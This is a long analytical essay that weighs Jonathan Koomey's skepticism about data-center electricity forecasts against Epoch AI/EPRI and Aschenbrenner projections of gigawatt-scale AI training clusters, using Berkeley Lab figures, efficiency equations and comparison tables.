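# Jonathan Koomey's skepticism about data-center electricity and forecasts of gigawatt AI training clusters

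## Koomey's argument and the history behind it

Jonathan Koomey is an energy researcher who has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s. He spent many years at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory in California, moved to Stanford University, and then founded a research firm, Koomey Analytics. He is a prominent skeptic of forecasts that data centers will cause explosive growth in electricity demand. He accepts that their electricity use is rising but doubts that anyone can tell how far it will rise, and he thinks the usual forecasts are probably near the top of the plausible range.

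In separate forecasts, Epoch AI (a research group that tracks trends in AI), Leopold Aschenbrenner (a former OpenAI researcher) and several AI companies expect the largest individual training clusters to draw between one and a hundred gigawatts of power by about 2030. A training cluster is a group of AI chips networked together to train one model, at one site or several. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Whether Koomey's doubts apply to these clusters matters for AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach given levels of capability), because many of the faster timelines assume that developers can keep adding computing power. Lower electricity use would not necessarily mean slower progress, since it could also come from chips and software that do more work with the same electricity.

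### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and clusters

Power, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the rate at which a site draws electricity. Electricity use, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the total over a period. A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the latest national count, reports that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. This is an average draw of about 22 GW.

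Developers tend to quote capacity, the most that a site could draw, rather than either figure. Smith (2025) warned in a conference talk that this makes conversions tricky. The previous edition of the count, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), shows how large the error could be. Shehabi and colleagues expected US data centers to use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, which is 37 to 66 GW if drawn evenly over the year. Their report gives 74 to 132 GW because they assumed that data centers use half of their capacity on average.

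Training an AI model means adjusting its internal parameters so that it learns from large datasets, and inference means running the trained model to answer users or do work. Koomey and Masanet explain in *Understanding AI Energy Use* (2026) that a single inference task takes far less computing than training, but that inference may come to dominate because it runs continuously and in many places. Inference servers already used nearly 60% of the electricity consumed by US AI servers in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab's 2024 report. A forecast about training clusters therefore covers only part of AI's electricity use, though that part is unusually concentrated.

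A one-gigawatt cluster running all year would add less than 5% to what US data centers used in 2024 and about 0.2% to the country's electricity use, an increase that could go unnoticed in national statistics. The low end of the cluster forecasts could therefore come true without a surge in national demand. A hundred-gigawatt cluster, at the high end, would cause a surge by itself, using 876 TWh a year, more than four times the 2024 total for all US data centers.

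### The claims of 1999

On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. The text is available in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), a collection from RMI, an energy research nonprofit. Huber and Mills estimated that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move two megabytes of data. According to RMI, they had prepared the underlying paper for the Greening Earth Society, which had funding from the coal industry's Western Fuels Association. Three claims spread from this work: that the internet used 8% of US electricity, that all computers together used 13%, and that the share would reach half within a decade or two.

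Koomey was then a staff scientist at Berkeley Lab and had already published on the electricity use of office computers, so people asked him whether the numbers made sense. He and his colleagues went through Mills's calculation and replaced its assumptions with measured data wherever they could. For example, Huber and Mills had allowed about 1,000 watts for a typical computer with its peripherals, while the average PC and monitor drew about 150. The resulting memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), cut Mills's figure for the internet by a factor of about eight. The group estimated that all computers used 3% of US electricity, instead of 13%.

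Koomey told Latitude Media in early 2025 that the affair had left him "pretty skeptical about these kinds of projections", because there were always people with an interest in promoting a story of fast growth. He still opens talks with the episode. However, he and his colleagues had primarily refuted a measurement. The forecast of one half started from a figure more than four times too high, and it had little support once that figure was corrected.

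### The record from 2000 to 2018

Growth did follow, but on a smaller scale. According to Berkeley Lab's 2016 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the electricity use of US data centers rose by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, by 24% from 2005 to 2010, and by about 4% from 2010 to 2014.

In *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, Koomey (2020) summarized global figures from a paper that he and four colleagues had just published in *Science*. Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances, a standard measure of computing output, rose to 6.5 times its earlier level, while data centers' electricity use rose 6%, from 194 to 205 TWh. Electricity use per unit of output thus fell by about 20% a year.

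Several changes produced this. Servers became more efficient, and operators ran more work on each one, so the number of servers per task fell by a factor of five. Storage drives used almost ten times less electricity per terabyte. Companies also moved their computing from small in-house server rooms to hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities of firms such as Amazon and Google, which waste less electricity on cooling and keep their machines busier. In the *Science* paper, *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues object to forecasters who extrapolate from the growth of computing alone and overlook the efficiency gains that accompany it. This is still Koomey's main objection.

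### Demand divided by efficiency

Koomey puts the point as an equation, which Koomey (2026), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a talk to Ohio manufacturers in August, sets out as follows:

electricity use per year = computations per year ÷ computations per kilowatt-hour

He calls the first quantity on the right service demand, the amount of computing that people want done, and the second computing efficiency. Suppose a company's servers perform 1,000 units of computing a year and get 10 units from each kilowatt-hour, so they use 100 kilowatt-hours. If demand grows tenfold and efficiency fivefold, the servers perform 10,000 units at 50 per kilowatt-hour, and electricity use doubles. If efficiency also grew tenfold, electricity use would stay at 100 kilowatt-hours. From 2010 to 2018, electricity use changed little because output grew 6.5-fold and efficiency a little over sixfold.

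Growth rates matter more than levels because they compound. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025) estimate that computing efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years up to 2000 and has doubled every 2.6 years since. The more recent rate is a gain of about 31% a year. If demand for computing also grew 31% a year, electricity use would stay flat. If demand doubled every year instead, electricity use would rise by about 53% a year and reach more than eight times its starting level in five years.

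The equation is true by definition, so Epoch AI could accept it as Koomey does. They disagree about the values of its two terms. Koomey argues that people habitually underestimate efficiency, which can improve very fast after the first rush of growth, and that they uncritically accept the industry's own hopes for demand. New services can also displace old ones or arrive later than expected.

A common reply is the Jevons paradox, the idea that greater efficiency makes a service cheaper and so raises total consumption. Koomey and his co-authors answer that energy is only one cost of computing, and that the extra use depends on how much benefit the technology brings. Electricity use by ordinary data centers stayed flat in the years after 2010, which supports their answer. They concede more to the objection in the case of AI, writing that researchers put all their efficiency gains back into better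 performance and electricity use went up.

The 2025 report adds a third factor, limits on how fast industry can produce AI chips and servers, backup generators and grid equipment. Shortages limit growth directly, and Koomey says they also push engineers to improve efficiency. He told Latitude Media about a supercomputer that Berkeley Lab staff had planned to run on 40 megawatts (0.04 GW). Steven Chu, then the lab's director, told them the lab did not have that much power, so they redesigned the machine to run on 16 to 18 megawatts.

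### Koomey's position since 2025

The February 2025 report found no evidence of explosive growth in national electricity demand, although some states and utilities were growing quickly. It did not rule out a surge, saying that if AI proves as useful as many people think, growth in demand for it "could indeed be unprecedented". It also described projections of computing's electricity use more than a few years ahead as "no better than guesswork".

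In March 2026, Koomey and co-authors at GridLab, which advises on grid policy, published a guide for state regulators who must judge load forecasts, the projections of electricity demand that utilities usually make. In his summary, *New report out today*, Koomey (2026) wrote that data centers' share of US electricity had grown from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. Koomey and his co-authors warn in the guide that developers may file inflated or duplicate interconnection requests, the applications to connect a planned site to the grid. A forecaster who adds up all the requests will count some data centers more than once.

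By the August 2026 talk, Koomey was willing to say that conventional forecasts are likely to be "at the high end of the scenario range". This is a milder criticism than in 2000, when he called the projections impossible, because a forecast at the high end of a range can still come true. In the same talk, he predicted "impressive growth" in AI's electricity use in the near term, said that nobody has any idea about the medium term, and urged planners to include scenarios in which AI's direct electricity use declines.

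Industry funds some of this work. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, funded the 2025 report, in which Koomey and colleagues also disclose funding for his other projects from Berkeley Lab, AMD, Amazon, Cadence Design Systems and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud division also paid for recent studies of data centers' water use, as Koomey (2026) acknowledges on his blog. Such companies benefit when regulators worry less about electricity, but they also benefit from a belief in boundless demand for AI, which Koomey attacks. He complains that forecasters treat Nvidia's business plan as their growth forecast. The funding is a reason to check his numbers, though many of the important ones come from Berkeley Lab studies that the US Department of Energy supported.

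### How well the history carries over

The analogy with 1999 is weakest on the baseline, because Mills had the wrong figure for electricity use at the time. Today's baseline comes from Koomey's former laboratory, and he co-authored the report that put US data centers at 176 TWh in 2023. Koomey often points out that historical estimates are still uncertain, but the dispute is no longer about a fourfold error in the US total.

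The years after 2010, when data centers' electricity use stayed flat, are the better precedent, but it stayed flat partly because of a one-time shift to large hyperscale data centers. In *Surprise!*, a post on the 2016 report, Koomey observed that nearly all growth in server shipments since 2010 had gone to these sites. In-house data centers still accounted for over 60% of the electricity that US servers used in 2014. By 2023 their share had fallen to nearly 10%, Berkeley Lab found, so there is little left to move. Over the same years, cooling and other overhead fell from 40% of data centers' electricity use to 30%. Eliminating all of it would save that 30% only once. When the host of the Latitude Media interview raised the objection about hyperscale sites, Koomey pointed to other sources of efficiency: new hardware designs, better software and algorithms, and chips that do only one task.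 These are real possibilities. His 2025 report cites a matrix multiplication that programmers and chip designers could speed up 60,000-fold by such means, but AI chips are already built for matrix multiplication, so they already have some of that gain.

Koomey also helped write a forecast that turned out too low. The 2016 Berkeley report estimated that US data centers used 70 TWh in 2014 and projected about 73 TWh for 2020, with use falling in some efficiency scenarios. In 2024, the laboratory's new estimates for 2018 to 2020 were higher than all of the 2016 scenarios, because the earlier team had not foreseen the rise of AI. The forecast missed by more than these totals suggest, because Berkeley Lab also revised the 2014 figure down to 58 TWh. Electricity use therefore rose about 30% by 2018, to 76 TWh, whereas the 2016 report had projected a 4% rise by 2020. By 2023 use had tripled from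 its 2014 level. Shehabi and colleagues, including Koomey, wrote that new kinds of hardware had "ended the era of generally flat data center energy use".

This episode supports Koomey's view that nobody can forecast computing's electricity use many years ahead, even experts with the best data. But it weakens his claim that forecasts err on the high side. The 2016 forecast extended a recent trend, just as Koomey says alarmist forecasts do, and that trend happened to be flat.

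Growth since then also poses a problem for his argument. The 2025 report argues that growth as fast as that of 2000 to 2005, about 16% a year worldwide, is unlikely to last very long in an industry that is now much larger. But US data centers' electricity use had already grown 18% a year from 2018 to 2023, faster than its rate of just under 14% in the earlier boom. Koomey replies that efforts to improve efficiency follow the rush to buy equipment. Companies bought whatever AI hardware they could get, as they had bought servers before 2005, and have only begun to use it more efficiently. He guesses that the growth may end after about one more doubling of data centers' electricity use. Koomey and Masanet are more guarded, writing in 2026 that it is "not yet clear" how much efficiency gains will offset AI's growth.

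All of this concerns forecasts for countries, regions and utilities. Koomey's 2025 report cites Epoch AI once, on the benchmark scores of language models, and does not discuss its power projections. When the Latitude Media host brought up Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers, Koomey did not name it in his reply. The report, the interview and the Ohio talk do not discuss Aschenbrenner's forecasts, so applying Koomey's critique to training clusters is an inference.

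The equation is easy to apply to a training cluster. Service demand is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and the power the cluster needs depends on how efficiently and quickly its chips perform them. But a developer who uses every efficiency gain to train a larger model will not draw less power as chips improve. Koomey and his co-authors say AI researchers have done this, and they expect it to change only if ever larger models stop paying for themselves, which they suspect may happen.

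## Projections that extend the growth of training compute

Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner both use the growth of training compute to estimate how much power the largest training runs will need. Epoch AI's main forecast is in *Scaling Intelligence* (August 2025), which two of its researchers, Joshua You and David Owen, prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an energy research nonprofit. *Scaling Intelligence* forecasts that the largest run will draw between 4 and 16 GW by 2030, up from about 0.1 GW in early 2025. A year earlier, Aschenbrenner had forecast about 100 GW for 2030. Both forecasts are about frontier models, those that used the most training compute at the time of their release.

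### The Epoch AI and EPRI forecast

The power that a training cluster needs depends on how many operations it must perform each second and how much electricity each operation takes. If developers spread the training over a longer period, a smaller cluster can do the same work. You and Owen therefore calculate:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in computing efficiency)

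In their example, training compute grows 4x a year, runs get 26% longer, and chips perform 40% more operations per unit of electricity. Power then grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27x a year, close to the 2.2x a year they found since 2018. Similarly, Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 20 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, but its cluster drew only about seven times as much power (150 MW against 22 MW).

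For the years to 2030, they chose a range for each input. Training compute has grown 4.2x a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6x to 4.9x, and they assume this growth continues. They call this a simplification, because growth this fast must slow eventually, "almost certainly by the 2030s".

Josh You and David Owen average two estimates of past growth in computing efficiency, 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips and 26% across a larger set of 47, to get 33% a year. Their higher figure, 52%, adds a one-time doubling over five years from training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process.

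Training runs have grown longer by 26% a year among notable models and by about 50% a year among frontier models, but the projection uses only 10% to 20% a year from now on. Many recent runs lasted about 100 days. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a run longer than 14 or 15 months would produce a worse model than one that started later and finished on the same day. Competition pushes developers to finish much sooner.

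You and Owen then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each of the three inputs from its range and combines them. The median result was growth of 2.6x a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2x and 2.9x. They applied these rates to a trend line that stood at about 80 MW at the start of 2025, below the 150 MW of the largest actual run. This gives roughly 1 to 2 GW after three years and 4 to 16 GW after five.

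The simulation treats the inputs as independent, though You and Owen acknowledge that they may not be. If developers cannot make runs much longer, they might build larger clusters to keep compute growing at 4.2x, as the forecast assumes, or they might accept slower growth in compute. This assumption is the main reason the forecast exceeds the historical trend, so You and Owen also extend the 2.2x trend directly, which gives the 4 GW at the bottom of their range. An appendix gives a lower estimate of 2 or 3 GW for the largest cluster by 2030, based on the 1.95x annual growth in the power capacity of leading AI supercomputers, although that dataset includes some machines for scientific research.

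In Epoch AI's summary, the researchers add that they did not model limits on power supply in detail and that the upper end of the forecast may not be feasible. Epoch's forecast has changed little since. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide Epoch updated in July, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue.

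Public data on training runs do not yet show the growth in power draw that the forecast projected. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which tracks the largest known run using Epoch's database, still put it at "over one hundred megawatts" in August 2026. The forecast's lowest path would have reached nearly 300 MW by then. But the database may be missing larger runs, because many developers do not disclose enough for anyone to estimate their power use, and models come out months after their training begins. The data are therefore too incomplete to show whether the trend has slowed.

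### Aschenbrenner's hundred gigawatts

Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024 in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He measures clusters in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time. He calls his figures, shown here beside EPRI's, rough back-of-the-envelope calculations.

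| Year | H100 equivalents | Cost of the cluster | Power, Aschenbrenner | Power, EPRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 GW | 0.1 GW (early 2025) |
| About 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | – |
| About 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 1–2 GW |
| About 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | 4–16 GW |

Aschenbrenner's power estimate is higher than EPRI's even though he assumes slower growth in compute: tenfold every two years, or about 3.2x a year, compared with EPRI's 4.2x. He assumes one kilowatt per H100 equivalent in every year of the table, so power grows as fast as compute. If computing efficiency improved by 40% a year over the six years from 2024, his 2030 cluster would need about 13 GW instead of 100, within EPRI's range. He also projects six years of growth, while EPRI projects five from early 2025. A sixth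 year at 2.6x would take EPRI's central path from about 10 GW to 25 GW.

Aschenbrenner did consider efficiency, although his projection looks like the neglect of it that Koomey and his colleagues criticized in 2020. He thought that further gains would be limited once designers had finished specializing chips for AI, and that after an unexpected breakthrough developers would use the same power to get more compute. He was too pessimistic about the chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a 2026 overview, still puts the improvement in AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. His table is also uneven, because computing performance per dollar improves by about 35% a year while performance per watt stays flat.

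His second point is harder to dismiss. If developers decide how much money and power to commit and then train the largest model they can, better chips will increase the size of the model but not the power used. In that case, the table's compute figures are wrong. Epoch AI, using newer data, found that a data center of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated. Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so his fast AI timeline does not depend on the 100 GW cluster.

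### Koomey's law and the efficiency of chips

You and Owen support their efficiency range with Koomey's law, the long-run doubling of computing efficiency. Under this law, efficiency grew 55% a year before 2000 and has grown about 30% a year since. EPRI's lower figure of 33% is slightly above the recent rate, and its upper figure of 52% nearly matches the earlier one. The forecast accounts for efficiency, which Koomey says many forecasts neglect.

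Recent chips have stayed close to these rates. EPRI's report puts Nvidia's B200 at 62% more efficient than the H100, or 27% a year over the two years between them. Google's sixth-generation TPU, its custom AI chip, improved on a previous version by 67% in just over a year. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest single AI site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its power capacity had doubled every ten months. These rates imply a similar improvement in efficiency for data centers, of about 43% a year.

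The cases below show how the forecast would change if progress were faster. They use different values in the formula, starting from 100 MW in early 2025. They are simple arithmetic, and neither EPRI nor Koomey published them.

| Case | Compute, per year | Run length, per year | Efficiency, per year | Power, per year | Power at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of EPRI's ranges | 4.2x | 1.15x | 1.42x | 2.57x | 11 GW |
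| Efficiency improves at its pre-2000 pace | 4.2x | 1.15x | 1.55x | 2.36x | 7.3 GW |
| Compute growth slows to 3x | 3.0x | 1.15x | 1.40x | 1.86x | 2.2 GW |
| Compute growth halves | 2.1x | 1.15x | 1.40x | 1.30x | 0.38 GW |
| Efficiency holds power flat | 4.2x | 1.15x | 3.65x | 1.00x | 0.1 GW |

If training compute keeps growing 4.2x a year, no plausible improvement in chips will keep power demand flat. Efficiency would have to rise 3.65-fold every year, and it rose only 1.55-fold a year in the best decades of Koomey's law. Longer runs would not help much either. If run length kept growing by 26% a year, runs would last more than 300 days by 2030, and power demand would still grow about 2.3x a year. But the forecast is very sensitive to the growth rate of compute. Halving that rate would keep the largest run below 400 MW, less than a tenth of the low end of EPRI's range.

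Engineers could also reduce waste elsewhere in the cluster. According to EPRI's report, cooling, networking and other equipment in the servers roughly double the power the chips need. The rest of the building adds another 10% to 30%. Training runs also typically achieve only 30% to 40% of their chips' theoretical performance. If engineers somehow eliminated all of these losses, a cluster could do the same training with about a sixth of the power. Growth of 2.6x a year would cancel that saving in about two years.

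### Software, algorithms and DeepSeek

Koomey told Latitude Media that sources of efficiency other than chips, such as software and algorithms, together offer "orders of magnitude" of improvement. In his August 2026 talk, he listed smaller models and datasets, special-purpose devices and lower-precision computation as other ways to deliver AI training.

EPRI's efficiency range already includes the move to lower precision, and the trend in AI chips reflects years of specialization. Better algorithms, however, reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance, so in the formula they would lower training compute and leave computing efficiency unchanged. You and Owen cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year over the past decade. Developers could have used those savings to train equally good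 models with less compute, but instead they increased compute fourfold a year on top of the algorithmic gains.

Faster progress in algorithms could still lower the forecast. Algorithms now improve threefold a year and training compute grows 4.2x, for a combined gain of about 12.6x. If algorithms improved sixfold a year and developers were satisfied with the same combined gain, compute would need to grow only 2.1x a year, and the largest run would stay below 400 MW.

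Many people thought DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had started such a shift. Its V3 model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with around 10% of the training compute, and EPRI's report estimates that it needed around 3 MW of power. Koomey and his co-authors were publishing their 2025 report when the news arrived, and they added a note saying that it underscored their point about software, algorithms and training methods. You and Owen answer that past efficiency gains have not slowed the growth of compute. They also point out that every large US cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment after DeepSeek released its next model, R1, in January 2025.

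A tenfold saving equals about two years of progress at the usual rate of threefold a year, so DeepSeek was impressive but in line with earlier algorithmic progress. If training power grows 2.6x a year, a single tenfold reduction would delay that growth by about two and a half years. To keep training power low, such savings would have to keep coming faster than before, and developers would have to stop using them to train larger models.

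### The Jevons paradox

The Jevons paradox bears on whether developers would stop. Koomey told Latitude Media that when cars become more efficient, people drive a little more, but that such effects usually amount to only 10% to 20%. He thinks executives who invoke the paradox are really claiming that demand for their product is infinite, and that people should examine this claim directly. He argues that demand for any service may level off at some point.

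He is right that cheaper energy does not explain the growth of training. Electricity is not most of the cost of a data center, so a company would not train a model four times larger just to take advantage of cheaper electricity. But developers increase compute because larger models have performed better and because competitors are doing the same, so Epoch's forecast does not depend on the paradox in this form. Ostrovsky writes that efficiency gains are making any given level of capability rapidly cheaper, but that "dramatic increases in model size" outweigh the savings. Koomey and his co-authors conceded much the same in 2025.

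New uses are also increasing demand for AI. Koomey lists AI agents, which carry out long tasks and use much more computing than a chatbot, among the trends raising service demand. The International Energy Agency's April 2026 analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also names the rapid uptake of energy-intensive uses as a reason that data centers' electricity use could exceed the agency's projections after 2030. Most of this added computing is inference, however. It gives companies more revenue to spend on training, but they need not spend it on a single enormous run.

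### Whether larger models keep paying

The dispute about training clusters is therefore mostly about how fast training compute will grow. Josh You and David Owen write that scaling might stop producing enough performance and revenue to justify its cost. They call this a key uncertainty, but think it premature to predict a major slowdown. Koomey and his co-authors call the same issue "an open question" that the market will answer, and in the meantime Koomey thinks forecasts that assume continued scaling are probably too high.

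Koomey's first reason for skepticism is cost. He told Latitude Media that a tenfold increase in compute had typically improved accuracy by 10%, 20% or sometimes 30%. That was affordable when the industry was small, but increasing compute by another factor of ten or a hundred now requires a huge construction project. EPRI's figures support this. The cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4x a year, xAI's cluster in Memphis cost an estimated $7 billion, and at this pace a single cluster could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

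He also argues that developers are running out of good data. You and Owen cite research that found enough text for several more years of growth at the current trend, and note that developers can also use images, audio and video. Companies have also begun to train models to reason through problems step by step, which takes more compute and improves with scale.

The case for continued scaling rests on past performance. EPRI's report cites scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as training compute increases, which have held over many orders of magnitude. Scores on standard benchmarks also tend to rise with scale, and in August 2025 You and Owen saw little evidence of a plateau. This suggests that more compute was still improving performance at that time, but it does not show that the next improvement will be worth its price.

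Koomey also doubted in early 2025 that larger models would stop making things up, and he expected companies' liability for the errors to limit demand. In his August 2026 talk, he still listed inaccuracy among the reasons users increasingly resist AI. Demand has nonetheless grown quickly. Ostrovsky reports that ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026, and that the revenue of Anthropic, the fastest-growing frontier AI company, rose about tenfold a year.

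Koomey's remaining doubt about returns concerns profit rather than revenue. In the same talk, he said that companies still charged much less for AI services than it cost to deliver them, although this was changing, and that returns on the invested capital would "maybe" prove insufficient. He had told Latitude Media in 2025 that OpenAI could not become profitable without higher prices and a massive increase in demand, and that increase has since occurred.

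Strong demand does not have to lead to ever larger training runs, though. *Power & grid demand*, an undated dashboard that draws on Epoch's database, lists GPT-5 at about a sixth of the training compute of OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5. Ostrovsky notes that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the research and development compute used by OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models.

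Companies' plans for their total capacity are therefore a poor guide to the size of one training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data-center capacity to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, or about 2.5x a year if it reaches 12 GW. This is almost exactly the rate that You and Owen forecast for the largest training run. But it is a company's expectation for its own business, which Koomey warns forecasters not to accept uncritically, and OpenAI could use all 12 GW without devoting even 2 GW to a single model.

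## What electricity records and construction show

Total US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, according to government figures Koomey presented in his August 2026 talk. It had grown only 0.3% a year on average from 2005 to 2023, so growth has picked up but is far from explosive. The growth is also local, with many states having none, Koomey notes. Of four major utility areas in Ohio, he found significant recent growth only in AEP Ohio's.

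National totals can hide fast growth in a single use, however. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers' annual electricity use grew by about 100 TWh between 2018 and 2023, so all other use must have fallen by about as much, or roughly 2.5%. In the early-2025 Latitude Media interview *A skeptic's take on AI electricity load growth*, Koomey said analysts still had to resolve this tension, because data-center growth is calculated and does not show up in national statistics. He suggested that weather and more efficient equipment elsewhere might explain it. In 2024 data centers' electricity use rose another 14%, or about 24 TWh, which was more than a quarter of the national increase.

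### How Berkeley Lab counts chips and servers

Nobody has meter readings for all US data centers, so Berkeley Lab builds its estimate from equipment. It starts with shipments of servers and AI chips, mostly from the market-research firm IDC, and assumes how long each type stays in service. This gives the number of machines running in a given year: 30.9 million servers in 2024, of which 4.2 million contained AI chips. The researchers then estimate each type's average power:

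average power = (power when working × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

An AI server that draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle would average 3.2 kilowatts if it were busy 20% of the time. Finally, the researchers add storage and networking equipment and multiply the total by a factor for cooling and other overhead, which averaged 1.45 in 2024. This gives 192 TWh for that year.

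Some of Berkeley Lab's inputs are uncertain. The lab used to assume 40% utilization for AI servers doing inference. After industry experts said the real figure was much lower, it adopted a path that reaches only 20% by 2030, although it still had no measurements to confirm this. It also assigns the world's entire supply of custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, to the United States, because it has no data on how many of these chips companies install abroad.

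The Energy Institute, an industry body, estimates that US data centers used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, Canary Media reported. That is about a third more than the roughly 234 TWh that Berkeley Lab's figures imply, so analysts disagree even about last year's electricity use.

### What the projection for 2030 assumes

Berkeley Lab's central projection is 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The range reflects uncertainty about the equipment. For example, assuming that AI chips last four years instead of five lowers the projection to 590 TWh, and assuming that inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle raises it to 782 TWh. The ends of the range combine all the assumptions that lower the projection or all those that raise it.

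Berkeley Lab's researchers did not model technological breakthroughs, market shifts, new regulation or shortages of grid power, because they thought estimating these would be speculation. The projection therefore shows what will happen if companies install chips as analysts now expect. Koomey's complaint that forecasters adopt the industry's sales plans could apply here, although Berkeley Lab explains its method and tests different shipment figures.

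Forecasts of chip shipments can change sharply. Analysts can rely on orders for only six months to two years ahead, and IDC has cut some of its unit forecasts for 2030 by as much as half while raising its revenue forecasts, because it now expects customers to buy fewer but more powerful chips. In early 2025 the International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method and projected about 430 TWh for 2030, below Berkeley Lab's range. Berkeley Lab attributes the gap to assumptions about shipments.

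### Koomey's guess of one more doubling

In the 2025 interview, the host asked Koomey whether US data-center capacity would double by 2030. Koomey was reluctant to give a number but worked through a case in which data centers rose from 5% to 10% of US electricity use in five years. He said another doubling would not surprise him, but "probably that's about it", and he expected use to level out afterward.

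The guess could mean that data centers' electricity use doubles or that their share of the national total doubles. Berkeley Lab takes its national total for 2030 from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which monitors grid reliability and draws on utilities' forecasts. NERC's figures imply that electricity use outside data centers will grow 24% from 2024 to 2030. If that happens, data centers could nearly triple their electricity use while only doubling their share. The last column below shows the shares if other uses stay at their 2024 level instead.

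| Case for 2030 | Electricity use | Multiple of 2024 | Share, using NERC's total | Share, other uses flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling from 2024 | 384 TWh | 2.0x | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Berkeley Lab, low | 521 TWh | 2.7x | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| Berkeley Lab, central | 649 TWh | 3.4x | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| Berkeley Lab, high | 843 TWh | 4.4x | 15.3% | 17.8% |

Koomey's guess matches Berkeley Lab's low case as a share of national demand, but it is well below the lab's whole range in terawatt-hours. The terawatt-hour comparison is closer to what he meant, because he calculated that a doubling would add about 1% a year to national demand, which works only if the total stays nearly fixed. Data centers would then go from using about 200 TWh to about 400.

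Koomey distrusts utilities' forecasts, but rejecting them does not support his guess here. If other uses grow more slowly than NERC's figures imply, data centers will account for a larger share of a smaller total.

In Berkeley Lab's central case, data-center electricity use passes 400 TWh between 2027 and 2028, so growth would have to slow sharply by then for Koomey to be right. It has not slowed yet. Berkeley Lab estimates growth of 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, and projects 29% in 2026, though the 2025 figure is also partly a projection. Koomey has done better on total electricity demand, which he thought might grow by about 3% a year once electric vehicles, heating and industry were included. The increases of 2.1% and 2.4% are below that.

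### How much room the national forecasts leave for large clusters

The next table shows how much electricity the largest forecast training clusters would use, compared with national electricity use, if each ran at full power all year.

| Cluster | Electricity use per year | Share of 2024 US electricity | Compared with Berkeley Lab's central projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8.8 TWh | 0.2% | 1% |
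| 4 GW | 35 TWh | 0.9% | 5% |
| 16 GW | 140 TWh | 3.4% | 22% |
| 100 GW | 876 TWh | 21% | 135% |

Even Koomey's modest forecast would allow several gigawatt clusters. A doubling would add about 200 TWh, and a 4 GW cluster, the low end of the EPRI forecast, would use about a sixth of that. A 16 GW cluster would use 70%, leaving little for inference and ordinary computing, which also have to grow. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster would use more electricity than all US data centers in Berkeley Lab's highest case. Conventional national forecasts are therefore consistent with the lower half of EPRI's range, but not with a 100 GW cluster in the United States by 2030.

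Real clusters would use somewhat less electricity than the table shows. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centers at 60% to 80% of capacity. A single training run also lasts only part of the year, and 100 days at 16 GW would use 38 TWh. But a company that had paid for such a cluster would be unlikely to leave it idle for the rest of the year.

National figures show little about how developers divide electricity between training and other uses. Berkeley Lab assumes that training used about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will use about 20% by 2030. Data centers' electricity use could therefore triple while the largest training run grows slowly. Construction sites provide more direct evidence of the size of training clusters.

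### Announced power and operating power

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large AI sites from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. It reports IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware. Companies often announce a figure for the whole site, which includes cooling and other overhead that typically adds 20% to 50% to IT power. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

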